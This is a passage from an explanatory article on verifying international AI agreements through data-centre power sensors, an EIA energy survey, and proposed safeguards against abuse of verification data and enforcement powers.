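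The same arrangement might suit power traces. The operator would store them, and the verifier could demand the few minutes around an alarm without holding the rest. Someone would still have to guard the sensor and the isolated system, and Cankaya accepts that physical security is a precondition. A verifier caught stealing secrets might lose all access, and an operator caught cheating might lose the benefits of the agreement, so each side's checks only have to make discovery likely enough to deter the other.

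### One form a year

Ordinary energy statistics are at the other extreme. On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of data centres with at least one megawatt of computing capacity. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects about 1,400 sites to respond, each spending roughly 8.7 hours on the form. It would publish the results only in aggregate, under a law that restricts such answers to statistical use. The notice does not specify whether the survey would be mandatory, although EIA (2026) said in an April letter that it was planning a mandatory one.

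An annual energy total reveals nothing about users or staff and very little about a company's models. It also reveals almost nothing about violations, because the operator reports the total itself and a training run can be a tiny share of it. The servers that Latif and colleagues measured drew about one kilowatt per accelerator during training, so 1,000 accelerators running for 29 days would use about 700 megawatt-hours. That would be about 0.1% of the 613,000 megawatt-hours that a 100-megawatt site running at 70% of its capacity uses in a year.

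In a letter from Senator Warren's office, senators had asked for more detail, including hourly and peak consumption. Hourly figures would help grid planning, but they are far too coarse to show the rhythm of training. The survey could be more useful for finding sites than for checking what they do. EIA's pilot questionnaires covered electricity that data centres generate for themselves, which doesn't appear on a grid company's meter. However, a verifier could not simply ask for individual sites' answers, because the confidentiality that encourages companies to reply honestly also keeps the data from other agencies.

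### Accepting the costs and limiting the power

The case for accepting some loss of secrecy depends on what would happen without verification. Baker and colleagues argue that countries may refuse to restrain their AI development if they can't tell whether their rivals are doing the same, even when they all fear the consequences, such as easier access to weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over AI systems. Restrictions without verification can also affect harmless uses along with military ones, as American controls on exports of advanced chips to over a dozen countries do. Baker and colleagues think checking how buyers use the chips could allow more trade.

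Power meters also reveal less than the alternatives. Shavit's scheme saves snapshots of the model, and Cankaya's network devices capture the inputs and outputs of individual workloads. A leak from either system would expose far more than a record of the operator's electricity use. But enforcing a ban on certain uses of an approved model requires that kind of detailed evidence, so the sensors that are easiest to accept are enough to enforce only some of the rules governments might want.

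Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise information and power. An agency that received readings from every large AI site would know who was training what size of model, and when. It could tip off a favoured company or its own country's military. Encryption wouldn't prevent this if the agency itself abused the data, which is a good reason not to give it the raw recordings.

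They also urge caution about systems that can punish as well as observe, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A power meter can't shut down a data centre, but an agreement could connect its alarm to a system that can. Whoever controlled the alarm threshold could then stop a competitor's work, and a false alarm would do much more harm.

Their other main safeguard is to monitor only very large projects, which leaves most companies, universities and individuals alone. This doesn't carry over easily to biology, because a single benchtop synthesiser can make a dangerous strand of DNA. A size limit would exempt some of the machines that matter most, and monitoring without one would cover a great many small laboratories.
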